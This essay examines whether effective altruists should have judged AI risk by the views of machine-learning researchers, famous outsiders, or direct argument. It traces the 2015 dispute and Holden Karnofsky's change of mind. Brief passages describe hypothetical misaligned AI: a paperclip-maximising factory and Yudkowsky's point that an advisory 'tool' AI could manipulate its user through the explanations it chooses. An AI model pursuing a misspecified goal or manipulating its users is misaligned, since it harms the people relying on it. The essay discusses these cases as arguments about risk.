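# Whether effective altruists should have judged AI risk by the opinion of machine-learning researchers

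## The dispute among effective altruists and the three ways of judging

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and working lives. The philosopher William MacAskill, one of its founders, defines it in *Effective Altruism* as using evidence and reason to find out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. He calls it a project rather than a set of moral commitments, so it has no fixed list of good causes, and its members often argue about which to support. In the early 2010s the best-known cause was global poverty, and members paid for malaria nets or cash transfers, often on the advice of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Others campaigned against factory farming. A smaller group wanted to prevent human extinction and saw artificial intelligence as the most worrying threat.

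Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom did most to press that worry on the movement. Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who founded the community blog LessWrong, helped set up the nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. It does mathematical research on keeping smarter-than-human systems safe. Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, popularised the term "existential risk" for threats of extinction or some equally permanent ruin, and made the case about AI at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). MIRI was already part of the movement by then. *Four focus areas of effective altruism* (2013), by Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time and posted online as lukeprog, lists it alongside GiveWell among the groups at that summer's Effective Altruism Summit. The piece makes the far future a separate focus area, arguing that if future people count about as much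 as present ones, nearly all the value at stake lies with the enormous numbers who might yet live. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-founder, published a long criticism of MIRI in 2012, but by 2016 he had changed his mind about AI risk as a cause.

A paperclip factory illustrates the worry. A human foreman told to make as many paperclips as he can will know to stop when the warehouse is full and to leave the wiring in the walls. A machine may have only the instruction. In Bostrom's version, the AI that runs the factory converts the Earth into paperclips, and then a growing share of the universe. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) adds a point that people often miss, which is that the machine understands its goal correctly and pursues exactly what its makers wrote down, but they wrote down a bad goal. The value alignment problem is the difficulty of giving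 a very capable AI system objectives that match what people care about.

Hardly any donor could check the technical case for AI risk, so people asked who else believed it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog, Slate Star Codex, had many effective altruist readers, recalled these exchanges in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* (2015). When he first took an interest in the subject, in about 2007, people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" believed it. Then Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk said in public that they were concerned, along with hundreds of less famous academics and investors. By his account, people now replied that a few professors and businessmen might believe such things, but never the people who actually build AI. Alexander quoted three articles from the press and blogs that took this line, and complained that they kept returning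 to the same few sceptics, chiefly Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, both leading machine-learning researchers.

This is Alexander's recollection of the argument, as someone who believed in the risk, and he doesn't show that the same critics made both demands. It is also reasonable to ask for better evidence after getting some. A famous physicist's opinion is better evidence than an anonymous commenter's, and an AI researcher's may well be better than a physicist's. Alexander still accepted the critics' standard and answered with a list of eminent AI researchers who had said they were worried.

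### The quarrel of August 2015

The argument inside the movement became public after the Effective Altruism Global conference, held at Google's campus in Mountain View from 31 July to 2 August 2015. Dylan Matthews, a journalist who admired the movement for its work on poverty and animals, expected to hear about those causes, but the main panel was about AI. Its speakers were Musk, Bostrom, Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Nate Soares of MIRI. In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), Matthews wrote with dismay that a "very white, very male" movement full of tech workers had drifted from fighting poverty towards paying for computer science. He thought "the computer science majors have convinced each other" that computer science was the way to save the world. Several attendees had told him that global poverty was a "rounding error"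 by comparison.

Matthews also attacked the reasoning. In a passage that Ball (2021) reprinted in *My expected value is bigger than yours*, he reported the common response when he voiced doubts at the conference, which was that even a very small chance of reducing AI risk beats poverty relief because 10^52 future people might depend on it. He argued that this calculation is worthless because nobody knows how small the chance is. If a $1,000 gift to MIRI cuts the odds of doom by 10^-17, it saves 10^35 lives in expectation and is a brilliant purchase. If the reduction is about fifty orders of magnitude smaller, the gift saves a minute fraction of one life.

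Ryan Carey, another effective altruist, replied within days. He granted that people who still used the tiny-probability argument were an embarrassment, but the organisations Matthews was criticising had disowned it years earlier. Philosophers call the argument Pascal's Mugging, and Yudkowsky had posed it as an unsolved puzzle about decisions, never as advice. Carey then went through Matthews's reasons for doubt: human-level AI might be impossible, intelligence might not be enough to let a machine dominate people, AIs might be tools with no aims of their own, and nobody could say what "friendly" would mean for a machine. Carey said that such reasons leave a person unsure but come nowhere near establishing odds of one in 10^50, and that somebody who is really unsure should put the probability closer to one half.

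He also answered the charge of self-interest. He said critics call people who worry about AI uninformed if they are not computer scientists, and accuse them of drumming up work for themselves if they are. A later reply, *No, CS majors didn't delude themselves that the best way to*, disputed the facts behind the charge, saying that the early adopters were more often mathematicians, philosophers and interdisciplinary researchers, and that its author had been studying genetics and economics.

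Alexander's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) illustrated the numerical point with an unlikely coincidence. He calculated a chance of about 10^-65 that, in one given second, a tornado, a meteorite and a terrorist bomb would all strike the same researcher, who had also just won the lottery twice, while the next presidential election (Trump against Sanders) ended in a tie. By Alexander's count, Matthews's smaller figure was 10^-66, so Matthews was allowing that an AI charity's success might be even less likely than this coincidence. MIRI gave its own view at the end of the month in *AI and Effective Altruism* (2015). MIRI thought catastrophe from misaligned AI highly probable if nobody acted to prevent it, said it would turn to other work if it thought otherwise, and told effective altruists not to donate "just in case".

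Both sides had a point about the mugging. Matthews reported what people at the conference told him, and Carey and MIRI reported what the leading organisations held. But the replies also changed what a donor needed to know. If a minuscule probability were enough, she could ignore how likely the danger was. Once MIRI rested its case on a high probability, her decision depended on whether that probability really was high, and she needed a source for her estimate.

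In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Matthews says that he was wrong in 2015 and that much of his scepticism came from how few people seemed worried. He had thought that if the danger were real, mainstream computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, as climate scientists do. Many effective altruists in 2015 were less sure than either camp. Jeff Kaufman, who blogs as jefftk, wrote in *Pluralism in Effective Altruism* that he believed the AI-risk advocates were wrong, but not so obviously wrong that discussion was pointless.

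### Three tests for a donor

Take a donor with $1,000 who cannot read the technical literature. She had three ways to decide on offer.

She could ask the researchers who build AI, which would take only a survey or a handful of interviews. But she would have to trust that skill with current systems makes someone a good judge of future ones, that the people who answer have given the question some thought, and that someone whose salary depends on AI can see its dangers and say so.

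She could go by the opinions of eminent outsiders such as Hawking, Musk and Gates, which takes even less work because she only has to recognise their names. She would be assuming that brilliance in physics or business carries over to a different subject. She would also be assuming that the three formed their opinions independently, which would be false if they had all read the same book and believed it.

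A donor could also judge the arguments directly. GiveWell's overview gives some idea of the work involved. Its staff had talked about the subject informally for several years, read *Superintelligence* and the replies to it, approached senior computer scientists in search of good counterarguments, and attended a conference on the question. They still labelled the result a "shallow overview". For readers with less time, they suggested two long, informal blog posts by the writer Tim Urban. A donor who judges the arguments herself need not rely on anyone's reputation for the conclusion, but she must trust herself to notice flaws that a specialist would notice, and she has no easy way to check whether she can.

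Hardly anyone in the dispute used only one test. Alexander counted eminent researchers in May and argued from first principles in August. Carey relied on argument except when he needed a date for human-level AI, for which he cited AI researchers' median estimate. GiveWell's staff began by asking why mainstream computer scientists had engaged so little with the subject, then read the arguments and found the published objections mostly unconvincing. People used whichever test suited the point they were making, which caused some of the confusion.

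### Four claims under one name

More of it came from the phrase "AI risk", which packs together at least four claims. A donor who gives to MIRI on account of AI risk is betting on all of them:

1. Human-level AI is possible within decades.
2. It could be catastrophic by default, that is, unless somebody takes special care.
3. Work done now would help.
4. This particular organisation deserves the money.

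GiveWell's overview takes up roughly these matters one at a time, and different people would know about each.

AI researchers are the obvious people to ask about the first, and surveys had asked them. GiveWell reports that many of them saw a substantial probability that machines would be able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. But people who study forecasting, or the cost of computing power, might predict the date as well or better. GiveWell itself thought it difficult or impossible to forecast this with confidence.

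The second claim concerns a machine that doesn't exist, and only some of the evidence for it comes from machine learning. GiveWell's impression was that existing methods had made far more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring suitable goals, and a machine-learning researcher would know whether that was true. But GiveWell's staff also argued that a modest gain in intelligence over their ancestors gave humans power over other species, which is a matter for evolutionary biologists. Whether a system that pursues a fixed goal would grab resources along the way is closer to a question for economics or the philosophy of rational choice.

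To judge the third claim, the donor needs someone who can say whether research on the systems of 2015 would carry over to much later ones. Machine-learning researchers' views on that are worth hearing, and perhaps so are those of historians who know how early safety work fared in other technologies. The fourth claim is about MIRI, a small charity with a budget of about $1 million a year. Its research used more mathematics, formal logic and formal philosophy than most machine learning does, so even an excellent machine-learning researcher might be the wrong person to assess it. An experienced grant-maker advised by a logician would be more likely to assess it well.

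The question of what experts think therefore has no single answer, and a headline that reports one can mislead in either direction. Two researchers may both say they are not worried, one because he thinks human-level AI is centuries away, the other because she expects it soon and trusts her colleagues to make it safe, yet they disagree about nearly everything a donor needs to know. Alexander noticed something similar in the sceptical articles, where researchers kept saying that AI was nowhere near human level, with no obvious path there, and that calls to ban AI research were idiotic. He agreed with both points and said that the leaders of the AI-risk movement did too. The first point is some evidence about when human-level AI might arrive, but neither has much bearing on whether a very capable system would be dangerous.

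The physician and effective altruist Gregory Lewis (2017) argues in *In defence of epistemic modesty* that laypeople should find the plausible class of experts and believe them if they converge, and otherwise have little confidence in any answer. Everyone knows to ask economists about the minimum wage, but people disagree about which experts to ask about AI risk, and that choice has to be made four times.

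### Impressions and all-things-considered beliefs

Suppose the donor applies more than one test and gets conflicting results. She finds Bostrom's arguments convincing, then learns that most of the researchers she respects do not. It helps to distinguish her impression, which is how likely the claim looks on her own reading of the evidence, from her all-things-considered belief, which is the probability she settles on after taking other people's views into account.

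Lewis illustrates this with a tree. Adam and Beatrice are epistemic peers, meaning that they are equally well informed and equally good at judging the matter. After they have shared every reason they can think of, Adam still puts the chance that the tree is an oak at 0.8, and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. An outsider who knew only these figures would have no reason to favour either person and would say 0.6. Lewis argues that Adam and Beatrice should both say 0.6 too, because they know that they are peers. Adam's impression is still 0.8, since the leaves look as oak-like to him as before, but his all-things-considered belief is 0.6. If Beatrice were a botanist and Adam were not, he should end up much closer to 0.4.

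If people report only the second number, the next person to average their opinions can count some of them twice. Suppose Charlie, a third peer, has an impression of 0.4. The average of the three impressions is about 0.53. But if Beatrice has already moved to 0.6 and gives Charlie that figure, he will average 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and get 0.6, because Beatrice's figure already includes part of Adam's opinion.

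People in these circles were drawing the distinction well before the quarrel over AI. The EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces it to a reader's comment on the blog Overcoming Bias, where Yudkowsky and others proposed names for it. In 2009 Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk urged LessWrong readers to state the two separately. Academic philosophers have described the same state of mind. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a person who accepts that the experts are probably right while her own first answer still seems right to her.

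In these terms, the donor forms her impression from direct argument, then uses the opinions of researchers and famous outsiders to decide how far to move from it. She can use all three tests without contradicting herself, but she still has to decide how much weight to give each. Lewis takes the extreme position that the donor's own conviction should count for no more than that of any one other peer. Yudkowsky and many of those who first took up AI risk gave their own reading of the arguments much more weight.

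## The missing endorsements of experts as evidence

Holden Karnofsky, by contrast, gave his own reading of the arguments little weight for several years and asked why so few people with relevant expertise had endorsed MIRI. He later changed his mind and explained why, most fully in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years* (2016). His is therefore the best-documented case of anyone using the expert test on AI risk. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving, gave its leaders' views, including Karnofsky's, a lot of influence over its grants.

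Karnofsky first heard about the value alignment problem in 2007, the year he and Elie Hassenfeld started GiveWell. He didn't think it was foolish. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle and saw no particular reason to assume it would share human values. But he felt unqualified to judge MIRI's ideas, so he treated the organization's lack of impressive endorsements as the most important fact about it. All sorts of people also told him the ideas were "wacky" or "silly". He thought ideas with so little support were probably unpopular for a reason, and that the people best qualified to comment would know the reason even if he didn't.

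However, he judged the problem separately from the charity. In a post for GiveWell (2010), he said that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject, but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for donors.

At least one expert had reportedly spoken in Yudkowsky's favor. GiveWell (2011) published an exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to MIRI. Tallinn quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, telling a conference of AI developers that "you really should listen to what Eliezer Yudkowsky says". This is a single remark repeated by a supporter, and Looks could have recommended listening to Yudkowsky without agreeing with him. Still, it came from the kind of expert whose silence Karnofsky had treated as significant evidence.

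### The 2012 critique

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute. Much of the post is direct argument. He said he had long stayed out of the technical debate because others were better qualified, but after many conversations with supporters and well-informed outsiders, he no longer believed his objections were a layman's misunderstandings.

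One of Karnofsky's objections was that a vastly superhuman AI built by MIRI with a "Friendly" goal would probably lead to disaster, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof that the goal was safe. He put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He also thought less general systems might change the world so much before any general AI arrived that MIRI's theory would be useless by then. His complaints about the organisation included a theft of $118,803 in 2009, when its budget for the year was $541,080.

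Of Karnofsky's objections, the one that bears on experts is his distinction between "tool" and "agent" AI. His example of a tool is Google Maps, which scores the possible routes to a destination by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the advice, and the program has no reason to trick her. Karnofsky wrote out the difference as two short sets of instructions. Both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then shows the user that action, its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries the action out.

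In most software, calculating is a separate step from acting, so a programmer can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky expected very capable AI to work the same way. He argued that such an AI, used as a tool, could help people design a safe agent, which would make MIRI's earlier theory obsolete. He also argued that MIRI was encouraging people to build agents, the more dangerous kind of AI.

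If computer scientists took all this for granted, it would explain why they ignored MIRI. They would see a charity worrying about a design that no sensible engineer would choose, and wouldn't bother to write a rebuttal. Karnofsky wrote for Open Philanthropy that this was his best guess in 2012. MIRI's supporters had given him no good answer to the tool idea, while friends in technical fields outside that community often found it intuitive.

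Karnofsky made that link from memory four years later. The 2012 post puts the tool objection and the missing endorsements under separate headings and doesn't use one to explain the other. Its paragraph on endorsements is about the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, not AI researchers. People had cited both men as impressive supporters, but Karnofsky wrote that neither seemed to hold MIRI's specific views. His conclusion there was also milder: if MIRI had argued such momentous claims well, it ought to have won better endorsements. Luke Muehlhauser more or less conceded this on MIRI's behalf. He said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, or wrong but never clearly answered in writing, and he put the tool objection in the second group.

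Yudkowsky first replied in the comments under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* that calling a system a tool does little to make the mathematics inside it safe. In a longer reply in June 2012, he pointed out that an advisory system still has to choose what to tell its user. If it chooses explanations for their effect on the user, it may end up manipulating him. If it recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody can confirm by inspecting the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted.

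In the same reply, Yudkowsky listed people who had thought about where AI was going, from the pioneers John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky to Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, and said that none of them had treated tool AI as the obvious solution. The leading textbook had three and a half pages on AI risk, and they didn't mention tool AI as a solution. Others thought the problem had an easy answer but disagreed about what it was. Kurzweil wanted people to merge with machines, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber wanted machines that value a certain kind of complexity.

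Yudkowsky was defending MIRI against the charge that it had neglected an obvious idea. But his list was also evidence against Karnofsky's guess, because an objection that most experts silently shared should have turned up in what some of them wrote. One of the experts might still have had a good objection, since several had called MIRI's project silly in print, each for a different reason.

### How much silence is worth

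In 2016, Karnofsky spelled out two assumptions he had made. The first was that the more important a topic is, the more likely it is to have a community of credentialed people with deep expertise. The second was that if those experts don't endorse an argument, the most likely explanation is that they have strong counterarguments and aren't bothering to engage.

Both assumptions often hold. When someone claims to have refuted relativity and physicists ignore him, their silence is good evidence that he is wrong, because they know the subject and would be very interested in a real refutation.

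Some invented numbers illustrate how much the inference depends on that second point. Suppose a donor starts out 30% confident that the concern about value alignment is sound. She believes that AI researchers have considered it, so if it were sound they would very probably have said so, and the probability of silence would be only 0.1. If it is unsound, she puts the probability of silence at 0.9. Bayes's rule takes the probability that the concern is sound and the experts are silent, and divides it by the total probability that they are silent:

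(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.03 / 0.66 ≈ 4.5%

Now suppose that the researchers have never engaged with the question. They would probably be silent even if the concern were sound, so she raises 0.1 to 0.8 and leaves everything else alone:

(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.9) = 0.24 / 0.87 ≈ 28%

The same researchers are silent in both cases, but her confidence falls sharply in the first and barely moves in the second. If she can't tell whether the field has engaged with the concern and thinks either equally likely, the probability of silence given a sound concern averages 0.45, and her confidence ends up at about 18%. It would be well worth finding out whether researchers have thought about the concern.

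But learning that they haven't only raises her estimate from 4.5% to 28%, still slightly below where she started. To reach 60%, she would then need evidence about four times as likely to turn up if the concern is sound as if it isn't, and the experts' silence can't be that evidence. By 2016 Karnofsky was calling AI risk an outstanding philanthropic opportunity, so he must have been relying on something else as well.

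### What changed his mind

GiveWell moved to San Francisco in 2013, and Karnofsky started to meet more people who worked on AI and machine learning. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's topics, or reluctant to discuss them for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have a concrete reason to dismiss the risks. This was his first real information about why the experts were silent. But it was second-hand, and researchers who are embarrassed to raise a subject may also keep quiet about their objections.

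According to GiveWell, its staff sought experts' views in early 2014, speaking to Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon in February, Stuart Russell nine days later, and Tom Dietterich of Oregon State in April. That June, Karnofsky considered two explanations for the field's inaction in *Potential Global Catastrophic Risk Focus Areas*, a post that appears under Berger's name but that Karnofsky says he wrote. Either the field was justifiably confident that nothing needed doing yet, or it was failing to act when action might well help. He guessed that the second explanation was correct.

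Karnofsky was already leaning that way when *Superintelligence* came out, but he says the reaction to the book changed his views the most. He had skimmed it before publication and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, only clearer and more careful. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore it or pan it. Instead the book got much favourable attention, some of it from famous people, and Russell agreed that there was a value alignment problem. Some critics in the field objected to Bostrom's ideas, but Karnofsky didn't find their criticisms compelling, and none of them used anything like his own argument about tools and agents. Friends in AI research also gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

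That last observation, if accurate, is the strongest evidence against his old theory, since people can't have been withholding a rebuttal to arguments they had never heard. But it too reached him through friends. Russell's agreement is on the record, but he is only one person and wasn't chosen at random. GiveWell's notes list him as an adviser to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded. Still, one textbook author's agreement is enough to refute the idea that anyone with the right training would see the flaw at once.

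The book's success also suggests that experts had been silent partly because of how MIRI presented its argument, since much the same argument did far better when an Oxford philosopher set it out carefully. Karnofsky had complained about MIRI's presentation in 2012. The missing endorsements had been fair evidence about MIRI's ability to make its case, but much weaker evidence about whether the problem was real.

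### The conference in Puerto Rico

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit that Tallinn had also co-founded, held a conference on AI safety in Puerto Rico. Karnofsky's team had paused its own investigation to wait for it. He sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford who was advising him. An open letter followed, and soon after, Open Philanthropy called the conference a major update. It said the letter made it fairly clear that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise saw real risks in AI and thought that useful research on them could begin.

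By 2016 Karnofsky was more careful about the letter. He said its statements were broad and that he had never taken it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. He relied on everything he knew by then, including reports from the conference, which convinced him that he had been wrong to guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments.

A conference is a very good way to bring out hidden objections, because a researcher who knows why the worry is mistaken can tell the worried people in person and has every reason to. But a researcher who thinks the whole subject is silly may not attend, particularly when the hosts include a major donor to MIRI. Karnofsky therefore learned that the people willing to attend had no devastating objection, but he could be less sure about those who did not attend.

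GiveWell inferred more from the open letter than it supported. Its staff weren't sure whether the signatories meant to back research on losing control of advanced AI. If they did, the staff saw that as a reason to take the problem more seriously. But the staff also saw a reason for concern if they didn't, because signing without a disclaimer suggested that they hadn't engaged with the question. If real support is evidence of the danger, its absence must be at least slight evidence against it. In the donor's arithmetic, a field that hasn't engaged puts her estimate just below 30%.

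GiveWell's argument is better read as one about funding. The staff were deciding whether to pay for preparation, and money goes further on a risk that nobody is examining. That neglect is a good reason to spend money on a danger one already finds plausible, but it doesn't make the danger more plausible.

Karnofsky also judged the argument directly, using evidence that didn't depend on anyone's endorsement. He had been learning about deep learning and reinforcement learning, in which a system finds out by trial and error which actions earn a reward. He thought reinforcement learning might produce an effective agent much more easily than an effective tool. Both methods also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a system reached its answer, and his idea of a safe tool had depended on people being able to see that. He still thought tools had some potential, but his strongest objection from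 2012 had lost much of its force.

### An important subject without experts

By early 2015 Karnofsky had decided that the value alignment problem was a real risk and that he had misread the lack of interest in it. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) says no mainstream field, academic or otherwise, could count as "the locus of relevant expertise", because the risks mixed technical and social questions, matched no recognisable near-term problem, and didn't naturally belong to any branch of computer science. He knew of nobody who was clearly an expert, or who had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom and the relevant MIRI staff.

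This refutes his first assumption, that important topics come with experts. (A later section covers whether skill in machine learning should count as expertise here.) But time spent thinking about a problem is a poor substitute for a credential, because people who decide early that the problem is imaginary move on to other work. Nearly all of those who have spent longest on it will therefore believe it is real, whether or not they are right.

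Karnofsky then became less inclined to treat a lack of endorsements from clear experts as evidence that an argument is invalid, and more inclined to give weight to arguments that the relevant people in effective altruism were taking seriously. He would spend more time on important-sounding ideas that seemed wacky, and would need less proof before concluding that an idea had failed to catch on because nobody had engaged with it. He still wouldn't bet on an idea he hadn't investigated thoroughly. He also still thought it highly defensible for people with very little time to stay closer to his old approach and give to GiveWell's top charities.

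The new rules help less than they might seem to. If the donor had started at 1% instead of 30%, uninformative silence would have left her at about 0.9%. Most strange ideas that experts ignore should probably start nearer to 1%. Karnofsky reconsidered AI risk because he had found the basic logic plausible in 2007, before he asked what anybody else thought.

### Whether he stopped deferring

Most of the events that influenced Karnofsky were things experts did or failed to do. Russell agreed with Bostrom, critics published weak objections, and nobody in Puerto Rico produced the argument he had been waiting for. In 2007 and 2012 he had only guessed what experts thought. From 2013 he tried to find out. When *Superintelligence* presented the case to them, he treated their reaction as evidence against his own forecast, which is close to the public test Lewis later recommended. Up to this point,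 he was deferring to experts more competently than before.

Karnofsky's support from experts is harder to assess here, because some of the people he relied on were his friends. *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Karnofsky 2016) explains how he arrived at a probability of at least 10% that AI would transform the world within 20 years, on the scale of the industrial revolution. The technical advisers he had talked to most were Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Steinhardt. He calls them "close friends" whom he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism, says that they were relatively junior and not a representative sample, and admits that it was risky to lean on them too heavily. He argues that he could have such long and detailed discussions only with friends. He also ran his main conclusions past a significant number of other AI researchers, in confidence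 and often in a hurry, and saw few signs that the conclusions were "clearly unreasonable", which is a much weaker test than whether the researchers agreed with them.

He gave surveys of AI researchers much less weight, mainly because he believed the respondents were answering without much thought. He preferred a few people who had thought hard to a larger number who probably hadn't. That preference may well be right, but a mistake that three friends share doesn't cancel out the way individual mistakes can in a big sample.

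He also shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford. He thought that his changing social circle had been a relatively minor influence. An outsider can't check that, but some evidence supports him. Amodei and Beckstead had both commented on a draft of the 2012 critique, so he already knew at least two of these people while he was a sceptic.

Karnofsky's new respect for what effective altruists take seriously carries a similar danger. They read and talk to one another, and Open Philanthropy's decisions were bound to influence some of them. If he counted their interest as new evidence, he might be counting his own opinion again, much as Charlie counted Adam's twice in the example of the oak.

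So he stopped deferring to a profession that he decided had no settled view, and deferred more to a small group he trusted. He also relied more on his own reading, most of all when he judged the critics of *Superintelligence*. In 2007 he had felt unqualified to say whether MIRI's ideas were important. By 2015 he had learned a lot, and he was deciding whether AI researchers' objections to similar ideas were any good. But someone who found those objections convincing could have watched the same events and concluded that the experts had finally looked at the argument and rejected it.

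## The warnings of Hawking, Musk and Gates as evidence

Some of the favourable attention that helped change Karnofsky's mind came from famous people who had never worked in AI. Stephen Hawking was a theoretical physicist, Elon Musk ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Bill Gates had co-founded Microsoft. They differed in how alarmed they were and in what they wanted done, but writers often quoted them one after another, as the science writer Michael Shermer does in *Apocalypse A.I*, which made them seem to agree.

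### What each man said

Hawking gave the first of these warnings on 1 May 2014 in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a newspaper article tied to the film *Transcendence* (Hawking, Russell and colleagues, 2014). He and his colleagues wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They gave no probability, but complained that hardly anybody outside four non-profit institutes was doing serious research on the problem.

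The Independent put only Hawking's name in the headline of the article he wrote with Stuart Russell and two physicists, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. His co-authors were identified only in the credits at the bottom. That October, The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* called the article simply "his essay". Many readers probably never knew that Russell, a leading AI researcher, had co-written the first of the celebrity warnings.

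Hawking gave his best-known warning about AI on 2 December 2014. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about the new software in his speech equipment when he said that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". He added, more firmly, that such a machine would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate and that humans "would be superseded". He was more careful in his written answers to Reddit users in October 2015, which *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints. He said that the danger was competence rather than malice, and compared it to an engineer flooding an anthill to build a dam. He also said that AI researchers had no consensus on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust a person who claimed to know.

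Musk was the most alarmed of the three. In June 2014 he told CNBC that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome". On 2 August he recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October, when an audience member at an MIT aeronautics conference asked him about AI, he replied that if he "had to guess" at the biggest existential threat, "it's probably that", and he compared developing AI to summoning a demon. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) omitted "had to guess" and "probably" from its headline.

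Gates gave the mildest warning of the three. On 21 January 2015 he told the journalist Steven Levy that machines whose goals conflicted with human ones were "very worthy of study and time", in an interview that LessWrong readers discussed under the title *Bill Gates*. He put himself nearer to Musk's camp than to Google's, but was "certainly not" in favour of stopping or slowing anything. A week later he too took questions on Reddit. His reply, which Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* quotes in full, was that machines would first do many jobs without being superintelligent, and that a few decades after that their intelligence would be "strong enough to be a concern". He agreed with Musk "and some others", and didn't understand why some people were unconcerned.

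Gates and Musk appeared together at the Boao Forum in China on 29 March (Liu, 2015, *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA*). Musk said that people should put vastly more effort into AI safety than into advancing AI. CSER's *Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015) reports that Gates said he took the risk just as seriously and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book.

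### The retort that none of them worked on AI

Journalists quickly responded to the warnings. Popular Science's *Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better* (2015) welcomed Gates to "the A.I. panic of 2015" and asked machine-learning specialists about the risk, including Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the two founders of Vicarious, an AI company. The writer said he had chosen them for their research records, not their opinions, and concluded that genuine AI researchers did not expect superintelligence to take them by surprise. A shorter piece in the March issue, *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity*, said more bluntly that even Musk and Hawking didn't necessarily have a solid understanding of AI, and that their assumptions owed more to science fiction.

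The reporter asked Vicarious what it was doing about superintelligence and gathered that it was doing nothing. Vicarious was a shrewd choice, because Musk said he had invested in it to keep an eye on the field, and he had also written that the leading AI companies had taken "great steps to ensure safety". The reply fairly counts against treating Musk as someone with inside knowledge. It gives no reassurance about the risk, though, since a company that had never thought about a real danger would have given the same reply.

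Fusion's profile of Andrew Ng followed in February and is now available as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*. Ng said that he saw no path from the software he was shipping to software that would "turn evil", and that working on the problem now would be like working on overpopulation on Mars. In May the technologist Ramez Naam wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) that none of Hawking, Musk and Gates was an AI researcher or had worked substantially with AI, as far as he knew. He quoted four AI researchers: Ng, LeCun, Oren Etzioni and Michael Littman.

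Naam was right about the three men's careers, but his account of who was worried left out Russell, who had signed the first warning a year earlier. Scott Alexander's reply to Naam named others, including Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. Some of the researchers Naam quoted were also rebutting a different argument from Hawking's. Littman dismissed the idea of computers "suddenly waking up", and Ng doubted that anyone was on the path to sentience. Hawking's example of the engineer requires only that a machine have a goal and the ability to pursue it.

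### Judging outside one's field

The retort still has a serious idea behind it. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) describes experts who make judgements in a field outside their own, where they lack the evidence, the skills, or both. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, who won Nobel Prizes for chemistry and peace and later promoted large doses of vitamin C as medicine. Success in one field makes the problem worse, because a person who is used to being right may not notice that he has left the field he knows.

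Ballantyne allows exceptions for cases where evidence from the trespasser's own field is enough to settle the question, or where his skills carry over. He thinks people claim these excuses more often than they deserve them, and he recommends either lowering one's confidence or working with people who have the missing expertise. He also points out that many questions are "hybridized", meaning that a good answer needs evidence or methods from several fields, so a specialist who answers alone is trespassing whichever field he comes from.

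The physicists were writing within their own field in only one sentence of the Independent article, the claim that no physical law prevents matter from being arranged to compute better than a human brain. This refutes the view that superhuman machines are impossible in principle, but it has no bearing on how hard they are to build. Impett complains in *Prometheus Wired* that Tegmark's later writing treats the laws of physics as the only limits and hardly mentions the practical difficulties of engineering. When Hawking told the BBC that AI would redesign itself faster and faster, he was making a claim about the pace of research, of which he had no special knowledge. He had followed the sort of remedy Ballantyne recommends when he wrote with Russell, but not when he spoke to the BBC on his own.

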